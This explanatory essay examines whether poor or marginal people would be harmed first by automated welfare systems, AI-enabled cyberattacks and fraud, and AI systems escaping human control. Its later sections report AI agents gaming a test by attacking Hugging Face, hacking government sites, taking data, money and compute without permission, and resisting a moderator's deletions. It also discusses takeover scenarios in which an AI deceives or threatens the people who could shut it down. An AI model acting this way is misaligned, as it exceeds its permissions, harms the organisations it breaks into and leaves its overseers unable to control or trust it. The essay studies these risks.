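Appeals overturned 92 per cent of the fraud findings that people challenged. The later review reversed a similar share of the computer's findings, which suggests that people who didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent. Without that review, the appeals would be weak evidence about them, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

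In April 2014 an administrative judge attributed one fraud finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS, and other judges referred to the same data problem. Each ruling settled only one claimant's case, and the agency kept making accusations by computer alone until August 2015.

### What better software would change

Robodebt's central step was simple division, MiDAS relied largely on fixed rules, and the Dutch model was far simpler than today's systems. Their mistakes are evidence about how governments treat people who depend on them, but have almost no bearing on what current AI can do. A modern language model could easily explain why averaging fails for a casual worker, but the Australian government went ahead with Robodebt even though its own lawyers had explained this in 2014.

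Governments can make mistakes on this scale without a scheme like Robodebt. Australia's benefits agency also used an older, unlawful method of dividing pay between fortnights. This produced debts of A$4.31 billion affecting almost three million people, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025).

More accurate software would wrongly accuse fewer people, but when fraud is rare, even a highly accurate system can accuse more innocent people than cheats. Suppose 1 per cent of a million claimants are cheating. A system that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest claimants would accuse 9,000 cheats and 9,900 innocent people. If the accused had to prove their innocence, more than half of that burden would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

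### AI in asylum and health decisions

Governments and insurers now use newer AI in decisions about people who are poor, ill or both. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (April 2025) covered two tools for staff who decide asylum claims. A tool that summarised interviews with applicants saved about 23 minutes per case, and one that searched for information about their home countries saved about 37. However, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the trial.

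Staff still made the decisions, so a bad summary would do harm only if the staff member reading it didn't notice. But asylum seekers have little power to object. Most cannot legally work in Britain during their first year of waiting, and a wrong refusal could send someone back to danger.

In health coverage, the people affected are less often poor. Patients' families have sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that more than 90 per cent of appeals against the resulting refusals of coverage succeeded, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients refused coverage appealed. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue, without ruling on those figures.

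In January 2026 the US government began a six-state trial in which private companies use AI to help judge requests for certain treatments under Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled people. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, though a clinician must approve each refusal. Medicare covers almost everyone over 65, rich or poor, so the trial is evidence that governments don't test AI only on poor people. Illness and old age can make it hard to appeal a refusal, whatever a person's income.

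A government can abandon an automated system early, as Amsterdam did. The city built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, and adjusted it because it was biased against people without Dutch nationality. *MIT Technology Review* and its reporting partners reported in 2025 that, in a 2023 trial on real applications, the model developed new biases and did no better than the city's own staff. The city dropped it after a few months.

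### Taxpayers and investors came earlier

In the United States, at least, automation reached tax audits before it reached benefits. In 1969, the tax authority began using computer scores to choose returns for audit, eight years before the federal government's first large project to match welfare records by computer. By the 1990s, lenders were using automated scores to decide on mortgages, which mattered most to people who could hope to buy a home.

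Automated tax audits fell unevenly. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, whose returns are cheap to audit by post.

Automated trading also reached people with assets early, and institutions can correct its mistakes quickly. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, partly because of trading algorithms. More than 20,000 trades went through at absurd prices, some at a cent a share, and the exchanges agreed that evening to cancel them. Michigan's claimants waited years for redress, though their losses were far larger relative to their means.

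Better-off people have also been quicker to use AI themselves. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of adults who had not gone beyond high school. Better-off people may therefore have encountered AI errors sooner, but unlike benefit claimants, they can stop using a system that works badly for them.

Automation can also help poor people by sparing them paperwork. In 2023, American states resumed eligibility checks for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. More than 25 million people then lost coverage. According to the health research group KFF, 69 per cent of them lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, and many may still have been eligible. Where a state could confirm people's income from existing records, it could renew their coverage without asking them for anything.

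Even this helpful kind of automation went wrong when software in 30 states checked the eligibility of whole households instead of individuals. Children who still qualified lost coverage when their parents' incomes were above the limit for adults. Federal officials, who had power over the states, noticed the pattern and warned them in August 2023. Within a month the states had agreed to restore coverage to about half a million people, so families did not have to win individual appeals.

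## Who would AI-enabled attacks and fraud hurt first?

Unlike the officials behind Robodebt, who had no particular victim in mind, attackers choose their targets. Poor people have little to steal and seldom hold office, so criminals and terrorists often aim at people with more money or power. But the people who bear the loss are often not the targets, so the economically marginal are not necessarily the last to be harmed. For example, when a gang locks a hospital's computers to extort money from the hospital, patients may die.

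### Hospitals that can pay a ransom

Between 2016 and 2021, criminals used ransomware to lock the computers of 163 general hospitals in the United States. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* (McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues, 2023) compares them with 4,368 hospitals that were not attacked. The attacked hospitals had average annual revenue of $361 million, against $222 million for the rest, and a larger share of them made a profit. About a quarter were rural, compared with nearly half of the others. These figures imply that about 5 per cent of urban hospitals and 2 per cent of rural ones were attacked.

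McGlave and colleagues suggest that criminals may have picked hospitals that could afford a large ransom. Hospitals with trauma centres and maternity units were also over-represented among those attacked, and a hospital that treats emergencies has a strong reason to pay quickly. The data cover only successful attacks, so the attacked hospitals may just have been easier to break into. But their electronic records were about as advanced as other hospitals', which is some evidence against that explanation.

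To find out what happened to the patients, the same research group, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, linked 74 attacks on the 163 hospitals to Medicare claims in a working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?* Ambulances often go elsewhere during an attack, so the people who arrive may not be typical patients. The main comparison is therefore between patients who were already in hospital when the attack began and patients who had gone home in the previous few weeks. The first group was already sicker, so the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals without an attack and subtracted it.

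In the journal version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) found that in-hospital mortality among these patients rose by 34 to 38 per cent, depending on which hospitals were used for comparison. The increase was 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points, according to the appendix, so about 5 in every 100 died in hospital instead of 3.7.

The working paper found a less certain rise of 21 per cent with one comparison group and 36 per cent with the other. It found no clear rise in deaths within 30 days. Some patients may have died in hospital slightly earlier than they otherwise would have, but the 30-day estimate was too imprecise to rule out a rise of a full percentage point. SecureWorld (2024) reports that the working paper estimated a total of 42 to 67 deaths among Medicare patients over six years. That total is small compared with the harms that most of the AI risk debate is about, though it leaves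 out younger patients.

Black patients seem to have fared much worse. In the working paper, their in-hospital mortality rose by 62 to 73 per cent. Neither the abstract of the published article nor its appendix includes a figure by race, so this result deserves less weight than the overall one. But it is consistent with *Rationing by Race* (Singh and Venkataramani, 2022), which used data on 107,000 admissions to a large health system and found that mortality rose for Black patients but not for white patients as hospitals approached capacity.

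Race is an imperfect proxy for income, though. Using it to identify the poor would misclassify both a retired Black surgeon and a white farm labourer. The working paper adjusted for whether patients also had Medicaid, a sign of low income, but gave no separate mortality estimate for those who did. It is therefore strong evidence that ransomware kills patients, but only indirect evidence about whether those patients are poor.

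Patients turned away from an attacked hospital mostly went to others nearby, where McGlave and colleagues found no rise in mortality. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, cites one attack in which the share of cardiac arrest patients at neighbouring hospitals who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent.

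Many rural patients have no second hospital within reach. Rural hospitals also have fewer IT staff, and their patients tend to be poorer and in worse health. Rural patients are less exposed to ransomware than urban patients but probably more vulnerable to it, though nobody has measured that vulnerability well. McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that the first study of the long-term effects on rural hospitals and on those that treat many poor patients received its funding only in 2026.

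### The clinics that Change Healthcare stopped paying

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims from American doctors and hospitals to health insurers. Its owner, UnitedHealth, one of the country's largest companies, paid a ransom of $22 million. Change Healthcare handled about 30 per cent of US medical claims, so the attack left thousands of providers treating patients without getting paid.

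Rich and poor providers both used the company, but the poorer ones could not last as long without income. According to Roll Call's *Hack poses financial problems for community health centers* (2024), a group of 274 non-profit hospitals and health systems had enough cash for 218 days on average. Community health centres, which mainly treat people on low incomes, had enough for 64 days in 2016, the latest year with figures.

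Weekly revenue at one health centre in Mansfield, Ohio, fell 72 per cent, from $650,000 to $180,000. If its costs had previously matched its income and stayed the same, enough cash to cover 64 days of costs would last about 89 days with the reduced revenue. A hospital with 218 days' cash could last about 300 days after the same percentage drop. The centre received $100,000 in assistance while nearly $1 million in payments was held up, and it had to borrow.

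The attack also harmed patients. Of the 408 health centres surveyed for NACHC's *The Impact of the Change Healthcare Security Breach on Health Centers* (2024), 62 per cent had patients whose care was delayed or who went without medicines. One in five centres said the attack had affected more than half of their revenue. NACHC is the centres' trade association, and only 28 per cent of the centres it asked replied, so the survey may over-represent those in trouble.

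After the Change Healthcare hack, the federal government offered advance payments, but providers had to apply for them. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) reports that only 11 per cent of hospitals applied and got money. Most of those received more than they had lost. Over 300 other hospitals had comparable or worse losses and received nothing, and these were more often rural or independent of large chains. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS' Change Healthcare hack relief funds overpaid most receiving hospitals* adds that they tended to show more signs of financial strain. An independent rural hospital is less likely to have staff whose job is to find and apply for such aid.

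### AI makes smaller targets worth attacking

AI played no known part in the Change Healthcare attack, but criminals now use it widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack while people chose the targets. Lone individuals attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. These are the most notable cases the company found, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

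Other reports suggest that AI-enabled attacks are no longer rare. In July 2026, the security firm Sysdig described what it considered the first ransomware attack planned and carried out by an AI agent alone (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). In a survey by another security firm, 84 per cent of ransomware victims said the attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Victims can only guess at an attacker's methods, and the firm sells protection against such attacks. Somebody intended all of these crimes, but AI agents have also carried out break-ins without orders.

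Cheaper attacks could make smaller victims worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs a gang $50,000 in skilled labour and one victim in ten pays. The gang needs a ransom of $500,000 to break even, so it has to target large hospitals and companies. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the gang breaks even at $20,000, which a school or a village clinic might pay.

There are early signs of such a shift. In September 2026, attackers locked 37 computers belonging to a group of British schools. Apparently a person set the goals and an AI model did the repetitive work. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) quotes the investigators' view that this division of labour "makes economic sense for attackers". But criminals attacked schools before AI could help them, and they still target rich organisations. The victims in Anthropic's report include an airline,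 an energy company and a large technology provider.

Wealthy firms are better defended. In *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Surnow argues that attackers will keep aiming at wealthy firms but the heaviest losses may fall on small and foreign ones. For the first two months after Anthropic released Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only about 50 organisations could use it to check their own systems. Anthropic later extended access to about 200, mostly multinational companies. A small charity has neither that access nor the staff to use it. In a World Economic Forum survey, 51 per cent of non-governmental organisations said they lacked the resources for cybersecurity (Ruger and Barbeschi, *Target-rich, cyber-poor*, 2026).

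Surnow expects farming and mining to suffer less because they are less digital and hold less personal data. As with blackouts, some poor people would be safe from the direct attack because they have little to do with the targeted systems.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

Biological attacks are rare, so the evidence comes from a few cases. The best documented is the series of anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and two senators in September and October 2001. At least four letters caused 22 cases of anthrax and five deaths. Nine of the 22 people worked for the Postal Service, according to *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

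The letter to Senator Tom Daschle passed through Brentwood, the main mail-sorting centre in Washington. Earlier GAO testimony, *U.S. Postal Service* (2003), gives most of the dates:

- *About 12 October*: the letter goes through Brentwood.
- *15 October*: one of the senator's staff opens it. Officials soon begin testing people on Capitol Hill and giving them antibiotics.
- *16 October*: the Hart Senate Office Building closes.
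- *21 October*: health officials confirm that a Brentwood worker has inhaled anthrax. The Postal Service closes the centre, and another Brentwood worker dies of the disease the same day.
- *22 October*: a second Brentwood worker dies of anthrax. The city's chief health official tells everyone who worked at the centre to go "immediately" for tests and antibiotics (PBS NewsHour's *Two D.C. Postal Workers "Likely" Died From Anthrax* (2001)).

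Nobody on Capitol Hill developed anthrax. Brentwood stayed open for six days after the letter was found to be dangerous. The two men who died, Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, had both sought medical help, but doctors did not recognise the anthrax and sent them home.

The official explanation for the delay is a mistaken belief about sealed envelopes. According to Government Executive's *Three years after anthrax, postal response system very different* (2004), postal managers knew that contaminated letters had gone through their buildings, but health officials advised them that the letters had stayed sealed until delivery. California Healthline's *U.S. Postal Service Underestimated Risks of Anthrax Attacks, GAO Finds* also reports that the Postal Service relied on those officials, who underestimated the danger, and that workers got medical help late as a result. GAO advised the Postal Service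 to "err on the side of caution" in future.

On this account, nobody decided that postal workers mattered less than senators, but the mistake could last because the workers were out of sight. The senator's staff knew what they had opened, but the workers who had sorted the envelope three days earlier had no reason to suspect it.

The case is limited evidence about the economically marginal. Postal workers had steady jobs and health insurance, so they were less powerful than the targets but not poor. The other three people who died were a photo editor at a newspaper publisher in Florida, a hospital stockroom worker in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Attackers also don't always aim at the powerful. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars to keep local people from voting, and 751 people fell ill.

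There is much less evidence about AI's role in biological attacks than in cyberattacks. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the seven kinds of activity it disrupted up to August 2026, and none of those cases involved its most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

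By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did not find that AI models helped beginners finish core laboratory tasks. In the trial of 153 people, about 5 per cent of those with AI models finished them, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is only weakly reassuring about current ones.

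If AI did help someone release a contagious pathogen, the choice of target would soon stop mattering, and the harm would probably follow the pattern of past pandemics. If the pathogen did not spread between people, the Brentwood pattern would be more relevant, and the people at risk would include workers who carry, clean or guard things for the target.

### Who loses most to fraud?

Older people lose the most money to fraud because they have the most savings. In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over told the FBI's internet crime centre they had lost about $4.9 billion, an average of $83,000 each.

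Young adults who encounter fraud are more likely than older people to lose money, but they typically lose less. In the Federal Trade Commission's figures for 2023, 44 per cent of people in their twenties who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with 25 per cent of people in their seventies. The median loss was $480 for people in their twenties, $803 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for those aged 80 and over. The FBI's average is so much higher partly because a few people lost their life savings.

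Neither agency publishes losses by income, so age has to serve as a proxy, and it is a poor one. A loss of $83,000 is 7 per cent of the savings of a retiree with $1.2 million, but nearly all the savings of a retiree with $90,000 and a small pension, who has few working years left to replace the money. The fraud may make her economically marginal within a week, even if she was comfortable before it.

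Small losses can also be serious. The typical loss for someone in their twenties is more than $400, and in the Federal Reserve's 2024 survey, 37 per cent of American adults said they could not cover an unexpected expense of that size with cash or its equivalent.

Complaints probably understate the losses of poorer people. Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, compared complaints with lists of known victims and found that victims in mostly Black and Hispanic areas were less likely to complain. This is again evidence about race, not income, but people of any race who expect little help from the authorities have less reason to complain.

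Whether victims get their money back also depends on how they paid. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. Thieves also copy food stamp cards, which have no such protection. Aspen Digital lists stolen food assistance and closed rural hospitals among the results of attacks on poorly protected places. Congress let states use federal money to replace stolen food benefits until December 2024.

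Some frauds work mainly on people who need money. "Task scams" begin with a message offering simple online work, which a wealthy person has little reason to answer. Victims who do the work see their apparent earnings grow, then have to pay a deposit to withdraw them. The Federal Trade Commission received about 20,000 reports of these scams in the first half of 2024, up from 5,000 in all of 2023.

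Criminals use AI for both kinds of fraud. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of his colleagues. Anthropic found scammers using AI for a romance scam bot and a service that created false identities (2025), and for a network of fake dating apps (2026).

The larger change may be in whom fraudsters target individually. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. When AI had researched and written a message for each person, 54 per cent clicked on a link, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 per cent for generic messages. Clicking on a link is still a long way from losing money. But tailored messages used to take an expert's time, which made sense only for a rich target. AI can now write one for almost nothing, even if the target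 is a cleaner with $300 in the bank.

### The people inside scam compounds

Many online frauds against savers in rich countries come from guarded compounds in South-East Asia, where some of the people sending the scam messages are held captive. Recruiters lure them abroad with offers of office work. Guards take their passports and beat or torture those who refuse to defraud strangers or who miss their quotas. In 2023, the UN Human Rights Office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people were held this way in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

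In this kind of fraud, the worker is harmed before the retiree he is forced to deceive, because he loses his freedom before he sends his first message. Their losses are harder to compare, since months of imprisonment and torture can't be measured in money.

The UN office found that many of the captives had degrees, spoke several languages and could use computers, because the work required it. The captives are not usually the poorest people in their countries. They often had no decent job at home but enough education to believe they could get one abroad. By March 2025, Interpol had recorded victims from 66 countries.

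AI could reduce or increase the trafficking of people to run scams. A bot that can hold a romantic conversation in fluent English can do a captive's work, so gangs might stop buying captives. But translation software also lets gangs use captives who speak no English, which would widen the pool of victims to people with less schooling. Interpol has reported that traffickers already use AI to write convincing job advertisements. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

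### When does a rich target protect the poor?

Attacks and fraud aimed at the rich spare the poor when the loss stays with the victim. Arup lost $25 million, and no clinic closed as a result. The casino operator Caesars paid hackers $15 million in 2023, according to Surnow. A company can pass on such costs through prices or layoffs, but a poor person who never visits a casino is unlikely to notice.

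That protection fails when other people depend on the target. Change Healthcare's owner could absorb its losses far more easily than the clinics waiting for payment could absorb theirs. It also fails when poorer people do the work that connects an attacker to a target. The sorters at Brentwood did this without knowing it, and the captives in Myanmar are forced to do it.

Better defences for rich targets can help or harm everyone else. If a bank becomes too hard to rob, criminals may turn to a credit union instead. But when a large company finds a flaw in software that small organisations also use, the repair protects them too. Surnow reports that companies using Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws within a month of its release.

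A security update protects a computer only once someone installs it. According to Surnow's figures, the typical time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A large hospital has staff who can install an update overnight, but a clinic whose technician visits once a month could be open to attack for weeks through a flaw that richer organisations have already fixed.

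## Who would be harmed first if AI systems escaped human control?

Many writers on AI risk think that an AI system that escaped human control and took over would harm rich and poor alike, because it might not need people at all. Criminals, by contrast, need other people to keep earning so that there is something to steal.

### A takeover that spared nobody

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI system could kill everyone on Earth within the same second. Such a system would have good reason to hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off, so there might be no earlier stage in which only some people suffered. It could kill people to stop them from interfering, or they could die because it used the land and energy they depend on for something else.

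The rich and the poor would then fare the same under all four meanings of "first." Everyone would die at the same time and with the same certainty, lose everything, and never recover. A private bunker would not protect its occupants from a system that could find them and had a reason to look.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good, one commenter wrote that there is "no story in which misaligned AI only hurts poor/vulnerable people". Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another commenter compared the danger to full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would not help very much. Someone replied that new technologies have always done more harm to people lower in society, and that even a slightly misaligned system would worsen the harms AI already does, but accepted that extinction might be an exception.

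The word "only" is all that makes the first comment hard to dispute. Floods don't hurt only poor people either, but poor people still lose a larger share of what they have. The reply goes too far in the other direction, since the telephone operators who lost their jobs to mechanical switches were not the poorest workers of their time. The reply is more persuasive about partial failures. Systems that could wreck a payment network will probably exist before systems that could kill everyone.

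One objection, based on Yudkowsky's argument, is that a system that could tell it would lose a conflict might behave well until it could win, so the partial failures would never happen. That may be true of some future systems, but in 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers before they were strong enough to get away with it.

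The comparison with nuclear war is also weaker than it seems, because even in a disaster that large, a person's chance of survival would depend heavily on where she lived. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, as smoke blocked sunlight and crops failed. They found that Australia and New Zealand would be among the few countries still able to feed their people.

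### Whose computers did AI agents break into in 2026?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test, so that they could trick it into passing them.

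According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. When it published the statement, the company had found no tampering with its public models but was still checking whether customers' data had been affected. Its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They had to run the model on the company's own computers because the commercial models they tried first refused to process material from an attack. Few small organisations could analyse an attack this way.

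A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or deleted anything. OpenAI did not notify Services Australia, which is responsible for the portal, until 83 days after the break-in. Services Australia also runs Centrelink, the benefits service behind Robodebt. The agent did not disable Centrelink's payments, but if it had, the people harmed would have been mostly poor.

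By mid-October, OpenAI had published details of 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to its agents' activity, according to *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

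Most of the known targets were technology firms and public bodies in rich countries:

- *Technology firms*: agents broke into OpenAI's own systems (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026)) and hit a customer of the computing company Modal Labs (OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026)). SiliconANGLE reports that models made by Anthropic hacked a cybersecurity company and two websites.
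- *Public bodies*: agents probed the websites of the US Education and Commerce Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Bacon (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. The research lab Transluce found attacks on two more Australian agencies and on a university library in New Mexico, according to Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*.

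There were exceptions. The activist outlet YAC News reports in *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) that Transluce also traced suspicious activity to a Thai drug-control agency. Another reported target, a UN data hub, belongs to no single country (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*). On a German wiki, a moderator began deleting messages that agents had left there, and the agents made backup pages.

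None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone or left anyone destitute, so they are evidence about which organisations agents attack, not about severe AI harm. Even that evidence may be skewed, because many of the agents were looking for statistics and so went to organisations that publish a lot of data. Victims also had trouble noticing the attacks. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose most of the cases, and a poorly funded ministry with no security team might never learn that an agent had been in its files.

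### Computing power, money and access

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. A system trying to operate outside human control would probably seek computing power, money to pay for services, and access to other people's computers.

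There are small examples of all three. ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without permission. The agent that used the wallet had described the money in its written reasoning as "effectively abandoned". Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the Hugging Face investigation lists shared infrastructure and credentials among the agents' less common reasons for joining the attack. None of these agents is known to have had a larger plan, but they took resources they had not been given.

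Rich countries and rich people hold most of these resources. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. The richest tenth of the world's adults own about three-quarters of private wealth, and the poorest half own about 2 per cent. The most useful passwords belong to staff at cloud companies, banks and government agencies. Some of those people could also shut the system down, so it would have a reason to threaten or deceive them before anyone else. The first direct losses would therefore probably fall mostly on the well-off and on institutions they own or run.

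Poor people could still lose money directly if many small thefts were easier for an AI system than one large one. To obtain $10 million, it could rob one company or take $20 from each of 500,000 mobile money accounts. A company that lost $10 million would call in investigators, but few police forces would investigate the loss of $20, even though that is a tenth of the income of someone who earns $200 a month.

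Cheap devices are also easy to hijack. In 2025, Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a network of more than 10 million infected devices, many of them low-cost television boxes. An AI system that needed computers could build a similar network. The owners would be early victims but would not lose much, and they might notice only a slower internet connection.

The larger losses would probably come from damaged services. The World Bank found that 40 per cent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024. If an AI system took over the computers that ran such a service, the phone company would lose revenue, but a market trader who kept her working capital in her account would be unable to buy the next day's vegetables.

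Attempts to stop the system could do similar damage. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of the RAND think tank examined drastic ways of fighting an AI system that had spread worldwide, including shutting down the internet and exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. If governments shut down the internet, the trader would lose access to her money even if the AI system had never interfered with her bank or telephone company. Governments might still be right to do it if the alternative was extinction.

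### If trade and food supplies broke down

A failure that lasted for months could also reduce food supplies, because modern farming depends on factories, fuel and shipping. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled how a worldwide loss of electricity would affect maize, rice, soya and wheat. They listed cyberattacks among the possible causes of the loss but did not assume that AI caused it.

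In the first year, while farmers could still ration stocks of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields fell by 35 to 48 per cent. Parts of Europe and the Americas lost up to 75 per cent. Most African countries lost less, because their farmers use fewer factory-made inputs.

Smaller harvest losses do not necessarily mean less hunger. The table shows what could happen to three imaginary populations if all trade in food stopped. The percentages in the first and third columns are shares of the food people need.

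| | Food grown before | Fall in harvest | Food left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich exporting country | 300% | 50% | 150% |
| Poor importing country | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Self-sufficient farming village | 100% | 10% | 90% |

The exporting country can still feed everyone after losing half its harvest. The importing country loses only a tenth of its harvest, but it has little more than half the food it needs because its imports have stopped.

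Research on the existing food system supports the assumptions behind this example. *Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) reports that how well a country's food supply withstands a fall in production depends mainly on its reliance on imports and its output per person. Major producers may also restrict exports when their own harvests shrink, so importers can lose supplies even if the exporters still have a surplus. Even without such a shock, about 2.3 billion people had moderate or severe difficulty getting enough food in 2024.

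Which countries would be most at risk depends on which exporters stopped selling. *International crop trade networks* (2019), which used trade records for 176 countries, found that southern Africa depends mainly on exporters in the Americas and Asia. *Shock propagation from the Russia-Ukraine conflict on international multilayer food production network* (2022) traced the effects of lost Ukrainian production through 125 food and agricultural products. Its results support warnings of an increased risk of food crises in Northern Africa and Western Asia. A considerable part of the losses arose because food producers could no longer get the imported supplies they needed. A country that raised all its own chickens, for example, could still run short of chicken if it could no longer import feed.

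#### Would subsistence farmers be safer?

A family that grows its own food with saved seed and hand tools would lose much less from a breakdown of trade than a city family. If an AI system disabled the world's ports, the farming family might be among the last to notice. This is the clearest case in which some of the world's poorest people could be safer than the rich, at least for a time.

But few farming families are fully self-sufficient. Surveys in eastern and southern Africa have found that many small farmers buy more grain than they sell, often in the months before the harvest when their stores are empty. Suppose a family needs 1,000 kilograms of grain a year, grows 800 and buys the rest with money from a son in the city. If the son lost his job and the market closed, the family would be a fifth short even after a normal harvest. A bad harvest would be more dangerous than it is now,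 because food aid depends on ships, fuel and foreign donors and might not arrive.

Hungry people from the cities might move to the countryside, where relatives would have to share what they had and armed groups could take the rest. No study has measured how subsistence farmers would fare if humans lost control of AI systems, so their advantage is an inference from how little they buy.

Low dependence on trade can also be a sign of poverty. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) ranks countries by total imports as a share of their economies. Sudan is lowest at 1.1 per cent, and the United States is also among the least dependent at 15.6 per cent. Yet in 2024 food security experts confirmed a famine in Sudan, where civil war had destroyed farms and markets. The ranking covers all goods, not just food, so it cannot show whether a country could feed itself.

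#### Which results apply to AI?

The results about imports would apply best to an AI catastrophe, because a country that can't buy grain is short of it whether the cause is a war, a storm or an AI system. The cold and darkness in Xia and colleagues' study would apply only if the AI system somehow caused a nuclear war, but their assumption that countries would stop trading food would be relevant without one. The Ukraine model probably understates the effects of a worldwide failure, because only one region lost production and other exporters could sell more.

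If farming failed everywhere, perhaps because an engineered disease killed the main crops, subsistence farmers would lose their advantage. People would need factories that could make food without crops, and rich industrial countries would be better placed to build them.

A national food surplus does not guarantee that everyone eats. If a rich food-exporting country lost half its food supply, prices would rise steeply unless the government rationed food. A poor family in Chicago could go hungry while grain sat in storage a few hundred miles away. The first people to starve could include the urban poor in rich countries as well as in poor ones, though a government that still functioned could prevent much of this.

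### Sudden or gradual loss of control

Wealth protects people mostly by letting them act while there is still time. Someone with savings could stock up on food in the first week of a crisis, buy a generator in the second and fly to Australia in the third. A sudden takeover would leave no time for any of this. It is uncertain whether an AI system could ever take over so quickly. The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence either way, because the agents involved were much less capable than the system Yudkowsky describes.

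A loss of control that happened in stages would probably hurt different people at each stage. So far, the main direct victims have been technology firms and public bodies in rich countries. If agents began to disable services, customers and benefit claimants without alternatives would probably suffer most, judging by earlier outages. If trade then broke down, the food studies suggest that people in poor importing countries would go hungry before most people in exporting ones. The last two stages are inferences, and no AI system has yet caused either.

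The stages might also be hard to recognise. If agents that escape control go undetected for months, as many did in 2026, people could believe they were at an early stage when the agents were already strong enough to take over. The rich would then have seen no reason to protect themselves while they still had time.

Nobody knows which kind of failure is more likely, so a person's overall risk has to combine them. Suppose everyone has a 5 per cent chance of dying in a total takeover, and partial disasters add 1 per cent for a rich person and 4 per cent for a poor one. The total risks are then 6 and 9 per cent, so the poor person is one and a half times as likely to die, although partial disasters are four times as dangerous for them. If the chance of a takeover were 0.5 per cent instead, the totals would be 1.5 and 4.5 per cent, and the poor person would be three times as likely to die.

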